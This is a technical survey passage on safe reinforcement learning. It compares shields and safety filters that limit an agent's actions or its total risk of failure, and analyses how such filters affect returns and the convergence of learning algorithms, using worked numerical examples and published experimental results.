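Filters with a fallback controller often choose a replacement that is much worse for the task than projection would. If an agent heads for an obstacle, the fallback may brake to a halt even when steering round it would be just as safe. Model predictive shielding allows any fallback policy, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* notes that reinforcement learning can be used to train one. But the fallback is usually designed to reach a safe state without regard for the task.

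*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines recovery regret to measure the return lost by using such a fallback. In each state where the fallback takes over, the loss is the best attainable return minus the return from executing the fallback action once and acting optimally afterwards. Recovery regret averages these losses over the states the system visits, so it corresponds to the per-step losses in the quadratic example.

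To reduce it, the method replaces the fallback action with the first step of a plan. The planner chooses a sequence of $n+1$ actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

subject to the fallback being able to recover from the planned states. The reward covers the next $n$ steps and the agent's own action-value function covers everything after them. For example, a robot may be able to pass an obstacle equally fast on either side, with a puddle further along on the right. If the puddle lies beyond the planning horizon, the rewards within the plan are equal, but $Q$ favours the left.

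The regret of the planned recovery decreases exponentially as the planning horizon grows, but the computation increases exponentially. In practice the horizon therefore has to stay short, which makes the quality of the recovery depend more on how accurate $Q$ is.

Over 13 test tasks, the method called on its shield 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% higher returns after training. A later comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* found a more mixed picture. Both methods were safe in every run, and their returns on three of the tasks were:

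| Task | Fixed fallback | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Driving past an obstacle | 8.31 ± 34.5 | 32.7 ± 0.21 |
| Balancing a pole, second version | 43.2 ± 11.1 | 65.1 ± 23.1 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 85.1 ± 8.17 | 81.2 ± 0.28 |

With the same fallback, the two methods allow the same actions, so an ideal learner would reach the same return with either. The large gap in the obstacle task therefore probably comes from differences in learning. The wide spread for the fixed fallback suggests that some runs learned to get past the obstacle and others did not.

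On the second pole-balancing task, constrained policy optimization got a return of 152, more than twice that of either shield, with a measured safety probability of 0.98. Some of the extra return may have come from taking risks, and some from visiting safe states that the shields' fallback could not recover from.

### What the filter has to know about the task

The nearest safe action is popular partly because a filter can find it without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. All the alternatives need more information:

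| How the filter chooses a replacement | What it needs to know | Does it leave safe proposals unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest safe action | Nothing about the task | Yes |
| Best safe action according to $Q$ | $Q$ for all safe actions | Yes, if the filter uses it only for unsafe proposals |
| Weighted projection | The curvature of $Q$ at the proposal | Yes |
| Learned cost of future corrections | A fixed controller and its expected corrections | Not always |
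| Several corrections ahead | What the agent will propose next | Not always |
| Planned recovery | The reward and the agent's $Q$ | Yes |

This information can be wrong for a new task. Suppose an engineer sets the filter's weights for the quadratic example and later uses the filter for a task that penalizes errors in $u_1$ more than errors in $u_2$, with cost $9(u_1-2)^2 + (u_2-1)^2$. The agent again proposes $(2, 1)$, and the old weights again give $(0.2, 0.8)$, which now has a cost of 29.2. Ordinary projection would give $(1, 0)$, with a cost of 10, and the best permitted action, $(1.8, -0.8)$, has a cost of 3.6.

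A filter meant for many tasks can avoid this by keeping the set of permitted actions separate from the rule that ranks them. The permitted set determines safety and can stay the same from task to task. An engineer can then supply a ranking for a particular task and use ordinary projection when no reliable ranking is available. A poor ranking will lower the return but will not make an unsafe action permissible.

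The multi-step filter needs the agent's actions in states that have not occurred yet, which it can get by querying a neural network but not a human operator. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest approximating the agent when it cannot be queried, and they obtained similar results with a simple model fitted to its behaviour.

If weighted projection or planned recovery uses the agent's current $Q$, the way it replaces actions changes whenever $Q$ changes during training, so old records of proposals become unreliable. Ordinary projection onto a fixed permitted set does not have this problem.

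## Setting the filter when a small risk of failure is allowed

A filter that tolerates no failure can judge each action by itself, because a safe action always leaves other safe actions available. This no longer works once some risk is allowed, because the risks of successive actions accumulate. In some systems, risk is unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) points out that if a robot can slip at any step, there may be no policy that is certain to stay safe. When risk is allowed, the constrained optimum is the highest expected return among policies whose probability of ever failing is at most a limit $p$.

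### Two chances to take a risk

Suppose a run has two stages. At each stage the agent can wait, which gives no reward and carries no risk, or take a risky action that fails with probability 0.1. The risky action gives a reward of 1 at stage one and 3 at stage two, even if it fails. Failure ends the run. The allowed total risk is $p = 0.1$, and there is no discounting.

| When the agent takes the risk | Probability of failure | Expected reward |
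|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Only at stage one | 0.1 | 1 |
| Only at stage two | 0.1 | 3 |
| At both stages | 0.19 | 3.7 |

An agent that takes both risks reaches stage two with probability 0.9, so its risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ and its expected reward is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$.

The constrained optimum is 3. Choosing at random between the actions can't improve on this, because each 0.01 of risk adds 0.1 to the reward at stage one and 0.3 at stage two, so a total risk of 0.1 adds at most 3.

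Suppose a filter permits every action whose own risk is below a fixed limit. A limit of 0.1 permits both risky actions, and the learner earns 3.7 with almost twice the allowed risk. A limit of 0.05 permits neither, and the learner earns nothing. No single limit gives 3, because the two risky actions have the same risk. The problem gets worse in longer runs. An agent that always takes the risk fails 65% of the time over ten such stages.

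An engineer could set the limit to 0 at stage one and 0.1 at stage two. But if the rewards at the two stages were swapped, the best limits would be swapped too. So the best limits depend on the reward, which the engineer may not know when building the filter.

### Shields that judge each action separately

Jansen and colleagues use a rule of this kind, which they call a $\delta$-shield. For each action $a$ they compute $\text{val}(a)$, the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking $a$. The shield permits $a$ if

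$$\delta \cdot \text{val}(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{val}(a').$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it permits everything. Because the limit is relative, the agent always has at least one permitted action, even when every action is dangerous.

In the two-stage example, waiting has no risk, so any $\delta$ above 0 blocks the risky action at both stages and the reward is 0. With $\delta = 0$, the shield permits the risky action at both stages. The introduction to the same paper describes $\delta$ differently, as a limit on how much an action may increase the risk compared with the safest action. Under that definition, the shield also permits the risky action either at both stages or at neither.

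Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still fail with high probability, because $\text{val}(a)$ is calculated for an agent that acts as safely as possible afterwards. They mention a stricter rule that blocks an action if its risk would exceed a fixed limit under the worst possible behaviour afterwards.

With a limit of 0.1, the stricter rule blocks the risk at stage one, where the worst-case probability of failure is 0.19, and allows it at stage two. This gives the constrained optimum of 3, but only because the larger reward comes last. If the rewards were swapped, the rule would still block the risk at stage one, and the agent would get 1 instead of 3. Jansen and colleagues also warn that this rule can leave the agent with no allowed action.

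They tested $\delta$-shields on the game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots while avoiding ghosts. To compute the risks they ignored the dots, which reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to about $10^{12}$, and looked only ten steps ahead. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes:

| Maze size and number of ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
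|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helped the agent learn, but in the larger mazes, looking ten steps ahead did not prevent the ghosts from surrounding the agent. The results also don't show how close the agents came to the constrained optimum, which is unknown for this game.

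A newer Python library, presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), also limits risk per action. It permits an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones. In a grid world with slippery tiles next to lava, agents with shields set to thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An agent without a shield kept falling in throughout training.

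Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold, but the guarantee covers only one action followed by the safest possible behaviour. An agent that took an action with a risk of 0.01 at each of 100 steps would fail in 63% of runs. This problem does not arise at a threshold of zero, which they used in a second test with a moving opponent.

### Adding the remaining risk to the state

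*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a method that limits the total risk by tracking how much the agent may still take. The method applies to finite models and requires knowing the transition probabilities that matter for safety.

Before training, the method computes, for each state $s$, a number $\beta(s)$ that is at least the lowest achievable probability of failure from $s$. It then adds to the state a risk budget $q$, the highest probability of failure the agent may incur from that point on. The budget starts at $p$ and can never be lower than $\beta(s)$. In a failure state, $\beta(s)$ and the budget are both 1.

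At each step the agent chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action $a$, and a budget $q'(s')$ for each state $s'$ that might come next. The shield permits the choice if every new budget is at least $\beta(s')$ and the expected new budget does not exceed the current one:

$$\sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, q'(s') \le q.$$

In the two-stage example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes the risk at stage one, the condition is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,q' \le 0.1$, so the budget at stage two is 0 and the shield blocks the risky action there. If it waits at stage one, it keeps the budget of 0.1 and can take the risk at stage two. The best return available behind the shield is therefore 3, which is the constrained optimum.

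If the allowed total risk were 0.19, an agent that took the risk at stage one and survived would have a budget of $(0.19 - 0.1)/0.9 = 0.1$ left, exactly enough to take the risk again. With an allowed risk of 0.15, the best policy takes the risk at stage one with probability 5/9 and always takes it at stage two, for an expected reward of 3.39.

The agent must be able to give different budgets to different next states when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the agent receives an offer only if a coin lands heads, and the offer pays 10 and fails with probability 0.2. With an allowed risk of 0.1, the agent can assign a budget of 0.2 to heads and 0 to tails. It can then accept every offer and earn 5 on average. If both outcomes had a budget of 0.1, it could accept only half the offers and would earn 2.5 on average.

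The enlarged process is an ordinary MDP, but the corresponding policy in the original process needs memory to track the budget. The original process may have no optimal policy without memory, because the reward is discounted and the risk is not.

**Safety.** The safety theorem guarantees that any policy the shield permits fails with probability at most $p$. To prove this, let $w_n(s,q)$ be the probability of failing within $n$ steps from state $s$ with budget $q$. For $n = 0$ this is 1 in a failure state, where the budget is also 1, and 0 elsewhere, so it is never more than $q$. If the same is true for $n$ steps, then

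$$w_{n+1}(s,q) = \mathbb{E}[w_n(s',q')] \le \mathbb{E}[q'] \le q.$$

The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, and so for the whole run. It also covers untrained policies, so the same bound applies during training and deployment.

The agent also never runs out of permitted choices. In each non-failure state $s$, the computed $\beta$ must give some action an expected next $\beta$ of at most $\beta(s)$. Even an agent with the lowest possible budget can then take that action and assign each next state its $\beta$ as its budget.

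If $\beta(s)$ is exactly the lowest achievable risk, the best policy behind the shield is the best policy with total risk at most $p$. For any policy that meets this limit, we can set the budget at each point to the probability that the policy will fail from there. These budgets are high enough because no policy has a lower risk than $\beta(s)$. Before a failure, the current probability of failure equals the average of the probabilities one step later, so the policy satisfies the shield's condition. The shield therefore permits every policy that meets the limit.

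The argument resembles the one for filters that allow no failure, except that the filter must permit all safe policies, not just all safe actions.

### When the risk estimate is too high

In practice, $\beta$ is an estimate. Ordinary value iteration starts with a risk of 0 everywhere outside the failure states and approaches the true values from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk and undermines the safety guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration, which gives an upper bound on the risk.

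An estimate that is too high keeps the agent safe but lowers its return. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 instead of 0 in every non-failure state of the two-stage example. The agent must reserve a budget of 0.01 even for the end of the run, so taking the risk at stage two requires a budget of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$. With a budget of 0.1, it can take the risk only 91% of the time, and its expected reward falls from 3 to 2.73.

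The 2025 theorem states that the return approaches the constrained optimum as $\beta$ approaches the true values, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below $p$. It doesn't specify how quickly. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supply a bound. Let $e$ be the largest error in $\beta$ and $s_0$ the starting state. If every possible total reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, the loss is at most

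$$2B\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{e}{e + p - \beta(s_0)}.$$

The fraction $\varepsilon$ comes from mixing two policies. The first is the best policy that meets the limit, with all its budgets raised by $e$ so that they are at least $\beta$. It needs a starting budget of $p + e$, which is too much. If the agent instead follows the second, the safest policy, with probability $\varepsilon$, the average starting budget falls back to $p$. The return changes by at most $2B$ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs.

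In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.01/0.1 = 0.1$ and $B = 4$, so the bound is 0.8, while the actual loss is 0.27. The bound grows as the allowed risk gets closer to the lowest achievable risk. If $\beta(s_0)$ is higher than $p$, the engineer can't build the shield, even though a policy that meets the limit may exist.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) tested their shield on a data-buffering task, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 safety-relevant states. The allowed risk ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. An agent trained with PPO inside the shield stayed within the allowed risk throughout training and testing in every environment. In the grid worlds, it earned a reward of 1, the highest possible, or almost 1.

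Two constrained learning methods without a shield learned to respect the limit, but neither optimised the reward in every task. The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than unrestricted PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in two tasks where it had to find a way round lava.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

The 2025 shield needs the true transition probabilities. If an engineer estimates them from data and treats the estimates as exact, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the engineer tries the risky action 100 times and observes 7 failures. About a fifth of such samples have 7 or fewer. With an estimated risk of 0.07, the shield lets the agent take the risky action at stage two and, 46% of the time, at stage one as well. The actual risk of failure is then 0.14 instead of the allowed 0.1.

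The 2026 method replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval. It computes $\beta$ for the worst probabilities in the intervals, and the expected new budget must not exceed the current budget even in that worst case. If all the true probabilities lie in their intervals, every policy the shield permits meets the risk limit.

The table shows the effect of the sample size in the two-stage example, using a 95% interval, if 10% of the trials fail:

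| Trials of the risky action | Interval for its risk | How often the agent can take the risk at stage two | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 to 0.176 | 57% | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 to 0.120 | 83% | 2.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.094 to 0.106 | 94% | 2.83 |

A larger model needs wider intervals because all of them have to be correct at once. For 95% overall confidence with 1,000 uncertain transitions, each interval needs 99.995% confidence.

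No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible, so the engineer has to know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability for those that do.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best safe policy in the true process. If rewards lie between $-Z$ and $Z$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\,\min_T\left(\varepsilon + \gamma^T + \frac{T\eta + e'}{\kappa + T\eta + e'}\right).$$

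Here $\eta$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities, and $e'$ is the difference between the lowest achievable risks in the true process and in the worst case. $\kappa$ measures how far below the limit some policy keeps the risk, even in the worst case. The proof considers a policy that acts normally for $T$ steps and then switches to a cautious one. A longer $T$ reduces the loss from switching but gives the errors in the probabilities more time to accumulate.

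The bound shrinks to zero as the estimates improve, but it is very loose for realistic amounts of data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.004$, it is at least 98% of the largest difference in return that the rewards allow. Achieving this $\eta$ takes about 20,000 samples for an event with probability 0.1.

The experimental results look better than the bound. The researchers compared four shields on two versions each of the buffering task, a grid world and Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and 95% overall confidence. Shields with intervals met the required safety level wherever there were enough data to build them, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as the samples increased. In one Pac-Man version, the researchers could not build the shield when they had too few samples. Shields that treated the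 estimates as exact often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level with small and medium samples.

The measured safety levels are imprecise because they come from 45 test episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. A policy that failed 5% of the time would pass all 45 about one time in ten.

### When the agent has to learn the risk

*ProSh* also tracks a risk budget, but it doesn't use a model of the dynamics. It limits the expected discounted cost instead of the probability of failure, and trains a critic to estimate the lowest cost achievable after each action.

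The ProSh shield changes the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. If the expected cost of the agent's proposed mixture of actions exceeds its budget, the shield adds just enough of the safest action, by the critic's estimate, to meet the budget. For example, suppose the budget is 0.05 and the agent proposes an action with an expected cost of 0.1, while waiting has an expected cost of zero. Ignoring discounting, the shield makes the agent take the proposed action with probability 0.5 and wait otherwise.

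If the critic's estimate is off by at most $\Delta$ for any state and action, the expected cost of a shielded policy starting with budget $x_0$ is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}.$$

The starting budgets in the main text and the appendix differ by a factor of $\gamma_c$, which is a difference of only 0.5% at the value of 0.995 used in the experiments. The error term, $400\Delta$, matters more. To keep the excess below 1, which is a tenth of the cost limit in four of the six tasks, the critic must be accurate to within 0.0025 everywhere, including for dangerous actions that the agent rarely takes.

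The optimality theorem covers only deterministic environments, where shielded policies can reach the constrained optimum if the starting budget includes a small allowance for the critic's error. The coin toss shows how they can fall short in a random environment. ProSh lets the agent choose a budget for each action, but a fixed rule divides it among the possible next states. Waiting carries no risk after either outcome of the toss, so the rule gives both a budget of 0.1, and the agent earns 2.5 instead of 5. The paper suggests that the agent could learn how to divide the budget.

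The experiments used six simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. On the two tasks that reward running or hopping fast, ProSh kept the cost below the limit throughout training. On the two circling tasks, it kept the cost below the limit after a few steps. On the two tasks with a goal to reach past hazards, the average cost was below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it.

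ProSh earned less reward on the goal tasks than two constrained learning methods that broke the limit. Like ProSh, PPO-Saute adds a remaining budget to the state. It stayed within the limit on the goal tasks but earned almost no reward. On the hopping task, PPO-Saute was safe and earned more than ProSh.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What it needs to know about the dynamics | What its theorems guarantee |
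|---|---|---|
| Limit on each action | Transition probabilities that affect safety | The safest policy remains available, but the total risk may exceed the limit |
| Risk budget with known probabilities | Transition probabilities that affect safety | Total risk of at most $p$, and the constrained optimum if $\beta$ is exact |
| Risk budget with intervals | Samples for every state and action, plus the possible transitions or their minimum probability | Total risk of at most $p$ with the chosen confidence, and a loss that shrinks with more data |
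| ProSh | Nothing in advance, but the critic has to become accurate | Expected cost within the budget plus an error term, and optimality only in deterministic environments |

The methods that use a model need to model only the part of the environment that affects safety, so the Pac-Man shields can ignore the dots. The optimality result in the 2026 paper also requires that the history of this part determine the full history. Pac-Man meets this condition if all the dots are there at the start, because the remaining dots then depend only on where the agent has been. If dots appeared at random, the best policy might take more risk when many dots were nearby. A shield that did not track the dots might then be unable to certify that policy, even if the policy's total risk was within the limit.

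## Choosing a learning algorithm that still converges

When the filtered optimum equals the constrained optimum, the best safe policy solves the filtered MDP. However, some algorithms that work well without a filter settle on a worse policy when trained with one.

### Convergence behind a fixed filter

Oh and colleagues argue for convergence by treating the filtered process as another MDP. If the filter is fixed, this MDP has bounded rewards and transitions that do not change over time. A convergence proof that covers every MDP of this kind therefore also covers the filtered one, with $P_\phi$ and $r_\phi$ in place of $P$ and $r$.

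They list three results that carry over: Q-learning with a table of values, actor-critic learning in which the critic learns faster than the actor, and soft policy iteration. Soft policy iteration is the theory behind soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that gives the agent extra reward for acting randomly.

Q-learning converges to the optimal action values, so choosing the action with the highest value gives an optimal policy. The actor-critic theorem generally guarantees convergence only to a point where the gradient of the return is zero, which can be a local optimum. Soft policy iteration maximises the return plus the bonus, and a filter can move that maximum. Of the three, only Q-learning's guarantee combines directly with the equality of optima to give the best safe policy.

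The carry-over also assumes that the usual side conditions hold in the filtered MDP, and Oh and colleagues mention step sizes and coverage.

**Step sizes.** At its $n$th update, Q-learning moves an estimate by a fraction $\alpha_n$ of the gap to its target. The fractions have to satisfy

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

If the fractions shrink too fast, the estimate stops short of its target. Suppose an action always earns 1, its estimate starts at 0 and $\alpha_n = 1/(n+1)^2$. The error then shrinks toward $\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}\cdots = \tfrac12$, so the estimate never gets past 0.5.

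If the step sizes do not shrink, random noise never averages out. A filter can create such noise in a process that had none. In the one-state example, if the filter replaces $c$ by $a$ or $b$ at random, the learner receives a reward of 1 or 2 for the same proposal. If episodes end after one action and the step size stays at 0.1, the estimate for $c$ fluctuates around 1.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. With $\alpha_n = 1/n$, the estimate settles at 1.5. Always replacing $c$ by the same action removes the noise.

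**Coverage.** To converge, Q-learning has to keep updating every action in every state. Oh and colleagues describe this as coverage under the executed policy, but the actions that need covering depend on whether the learner records the action it proposed or the one that was executed. A learner that records proposals has to keep proposing every action, including the unsafe ones, which the filter makes harmless. A learner that records executed actions can cover only the safe ones, which is enough if its updates take the maximum over safe actions alone.

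In experiments by Oh and colleagues, the SAC agents' return levelled off behind both filters, within 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, and varied little across five random seeds. This fits the theorem but does not test it, since the agents used neural networks and a flat curve can also indicate a local optimum.

On the circle task, the agent behind the simulation-based filter levelled off much sooner than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed the many proposals that would have led into the wall, leaving more useful experience. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it neither predicts nor rules out this speed-up.

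### Shields with an internal state

Alshiekh and colleagues had already made a similar argument for finite models. They combine the environment's state with the shield's internal state into one larger process, the product MDP. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one if the learner observes the shield's state and the shield's way of replacing actions does not change over time.

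As with the earlier filter that forced extra steps, a learner that cannot see the shield's state may get different results from the same proposal. In one example, a water tank's inflow valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear, so the shield's response to a proposal to open the valve depends on how long ago the valve closed.

The learner can do without this information if the environment's current state already determines the shield's state. This is often true of rules such as "never touch a wall", which concern only the present. The tank's valve rule depends on the past, so it does not qualify.

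The condition on replacements allows the filter to choose randomly among the safe actions. The probabilities may depend on the state and the proposed action, but they must not change over time. Otherwise, the product process has no fixed transition probabilities and is not an MDP.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and picks a different action only if none is safe. The agent can then use one observed result to update the values of several actions.

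This speeds up learning but complicates the convergence argument, because the proposal is now the whole list. With four moves and lists of three, each state has 24 possible proposals. A learner that stores one value per move does not solve that process exactly, because the result of putting an unsafe move first depends on which move comes second. The best attainable value is probably unaffected, as with random replacement.

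One test of the lists used a 15 × 9 grid world where a robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the agent that submitted lists of three moves, with no penalty when the shield corrected it, found the optimal path. Agents that proposed a single move or were penalized for corrections learned a worse path. The shield came from an exact model, so neither single proposals nor penalties lower the optimum. The other agents therefore probably learned more slowly, and their results show how far a finite run can be from the limit in a convergence theorem.

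### Policy gradient with a softmax policy

With finitely many states and actions, a softmax policy stores a number $\theta_{s,a}$, called a logit, for each state and action. It chooses actions with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta_{s,a'}}}.$$

A known theorem guarantees that following the exact gradient of the return converges to the optimal value in every state from any initial logits. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, a constant step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, and a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. In the filtered MDP, "every state" means every state in $\Omega^*$.

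The condition on the starting distribution comes from the form of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d(s)\, \pi(a|s)\, \big(Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $s$. If the agent hardly ever visits a state, the logits there hardly change. A softmax policy keeps visiting every reachable state, but its visits can become ever rarer during training. Starting some episodes in each state keeps $d(s)$ above a fixed minimum.

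The theorem assumes exact gradients, while a real learner estimates them from samples. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest step size it covers is about one ten-millionth, far smaller than those used in practice.

Suppose the agent makes one decision per episode, choosing among a good action that earns 1, a bad action that earns 0, and an unsafe action that the filter replaces with one of the other two. If $J$ is the expected reward and $r_i$ is the reward for action $i$ after filtering, the gradient for action $i$ is $\pi_i (r_i - J)$. The agent starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3.

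If the unsafe action becomes the good one, the expected reward at the start is 2/3. If it becomes the bad one, the expected reward is 1/3. The table shows what follows when the agent takes small steps of size 0.1:

| The unsafe action becomes | First gradient for (good, bad, unsafe) | Final probabilities for (good, bad, unsafe) | Updates until the expected reward reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (1/9, −2/9, 1/9) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | About 700 |
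| Bad | (2/9, −1/9, −1/9) | (1, 0, 0) | About 740 |

Both runs approach a reward of 1, as the theorem guarantees. But when the filter replaces the unsafe action with the good one, both actions earn the same reward, and the agent still proposes the unsafe one half the time.

The split is even because the two actions start with equal probability. Each of the two logits grows in proportion to its own action's probability, so the action that starts out more likely increases its lead. If the agent starts by proposing the unsafe action with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/4 each, it proposes the unsafe one about 85% of the time when the reward reaches 0.99, and in the limit it proposes nothing else. Convergence of the return is therefore weak evidence about what the policy would do without its filter.

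The choice of replacement matters more when there are many unsafe actions. With ten unsafe actions, the agent needs about 850 updates to reach 0.99 if the filter replaces them all with the good action, and about 1,140 if it replaces them all with the bad one.

**Reweighting instead of replacing.** A shield can avoid aliasing by changing the probabilities of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with probabilistic logic shields, and claim that the method keeps the convergence guarantees of the policy gradient algorithm it builds on. The shield multiplies each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe and then rescales:

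$$\pi^+(a|s) = \frac{\pi(a|s)\,\Pr[\text{safe}\,|\,s,a]}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\,\Pr[\text{safe}\,|\,s,a']}.$$

If the shield identifies the safe actions with certainty, the agent executes a softmax policy over only those actions. The first gradient in the example becomes $(1/4, -1/4, 0)$. The unsafe action does not affect learning, and the softmax theorem applies to the remaining actions.

When the safety probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the agent can undo the reweighting. If the shield halves the weight of a risky action, the agent can restore it by adding $\ln 2$ to that action's logit. An agent that maximises reward alone will learn to choose the most rewarding action, however risky, so its training objective also needs a term for safety.

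### Entropy bonuses

Many algorithms, including SAC, reward the agent for keeping its policy random. They add the policy's entropy $H$, a measure of randomness, multiplied by a weight $\tau$ called the temperature. For a single decision with action values $q_i$, the agent maximises

$$\sum_i p_i q_i + \tau H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

and the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{q_i/\tau}$.

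Suppose there are two safe actions with values 1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 0.1. The worse action gets $e^{-1} = 0.37$ times the weight of the better one, so the agent executes it 27% of the time. Now suppose there are also ten unsafe actions that the filter replaces with the worse action. Each also has the value 0.9, so the worse action has a total weight of $11e^{-1} = 4.05$ against 1 for the better one, and the agent executes it 80% of the time.

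| What the filter does with the unsafe actions | Worse action executed at $\tau = 0.1$ | Worse action executed at $\tau = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| There are no unsafe actions | 27% | 0.7% |
| Turns all ten into the worse action | 80% | 6.9% |
| Turns all ten into the better action | 3.2% | 0.06% |

The filter is least-restrictive in every row, so the best attainable reward is 1 throughout. The shift comes from the bonus, which measures the randomness of the proposals. For a filter that always replaces the same proposal by the same action, this splits into two parts:

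$$H(\text{proposed}) = H(\text{executed}) + H(\text{proposed}\,|\,\text{executed}).$$

The last term rewards the agent for varying its proposals even when the executed action stays the same. If eleven proposals lead to one action, that action gets a bonus of up to $\tau \ln 11 = 0.24$, which can raise the worse action from 0.9 to an effective 1.14.

With continuous actions, projection gives this advantage to the boundary of the safe action set. For the car at $(4,3)$, the safe accelerations run from $-2$ to $0$, and projection turns every proposal above $0$ into $0$. If all safe accelerations had equal value, the bonus would be largest for proposals spread evenly between $-2$ and $2$, so the car would execute an acceleration of $0$ half the time.

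The loss is limited. The agent's policy maximises return plus bonus, and the bonus is never negative, so its return is below the optimum by at most the bonus it collects. With $N$ possible proposals and a discounted run, that is at most

$$\frac{\tau \ln N}{1-\gamma}.$$

The single decision above has no discounting, so the bound is $0.1 \ln 12 = 0.25$. The actual loss is 0.08, compared with 0.03 without the unsafe actions. At a fixed temperature, computing the bonus from the executed actions or letting the agent choose only among safe ones reduces the loss to 0.03. Lowering the temperature towards zero during training removes the loss entirely, with or without either change.

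Oh and colleagues' guarantee for nearly optimal policies still applies to an agent trained this way, but the temperature limits how close to optimal the agent gets.

### Gradients for continuous actions

When actions are continuous, the policy is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and a projection filter sits between its output and the system. A learner that ignores the projection when it computes the gradient can follow the wrong direction. Gros and colleagues derive corrections for deterministic and random policies. They work with costs, so lower is better.

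**Deterministic policies.** The correct gradient contains an extra matrix $M$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\; M(s)\; \nabla_u A(s,u)\big], \qquad u = \phi(s, \pi_\theta(s)).$$

The advantage $A(s,u)$ is the cost of executing $u$ in state $s$ and then following the filtered policy, minus the expected cost of following that policy from $s$. The matrix $M(s)$ measures how the executed action changes when the proposal changes. It is the identity where the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. Where linear limits bind, it keeps the part of the gradient along them and removes the part across them.

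In the earlier quadratic example, the filter turned the proposal $(2,1)$ into $(1,0)$, because the two numbers could add up to at most 1. The gradient of the cost at $(1,0)$ is $(-2,-18)$. Multiplying by

$$M = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

gives $(8,-8)$, so the learner should lower $u_1$ and raise $u_2$. Without $M$, it would raise both.

The mistake is harmless in this one state because projection cancels equal changes to both numbers, but it is harmful when the same parameters also determine the action in other states.

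Suppose the agent proposes the same number $\theta$ in two equally likely states. In one, the filter caps the action $u$ at 1 and the cost is $(u-3)^2$. In the other, there is no cap and the cost is $u^2$. The average cost falls as $\theta$ rises to 1. Above 1, raising $\theta$ doesn't change the action in the capped state and adds cost in the other, so the best choice is $\theta = 1$, with an average cost of $(4+1)/2 = 2.5$.

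A learner that omits $M$ still includes the slope of $-4$ in the capped state, which pushes $\theta$ up. In the other state the slope is $2\theta$, so the learner stops when $-4 + 2\theta = 0$, at $\theta = 2$. Its average cost is $(4+4)/2 = 4$. With the correction, $M = 0$ in the capped state whenever the proposal exceeds the cap, so the learner moves $\theta$ back to 1.

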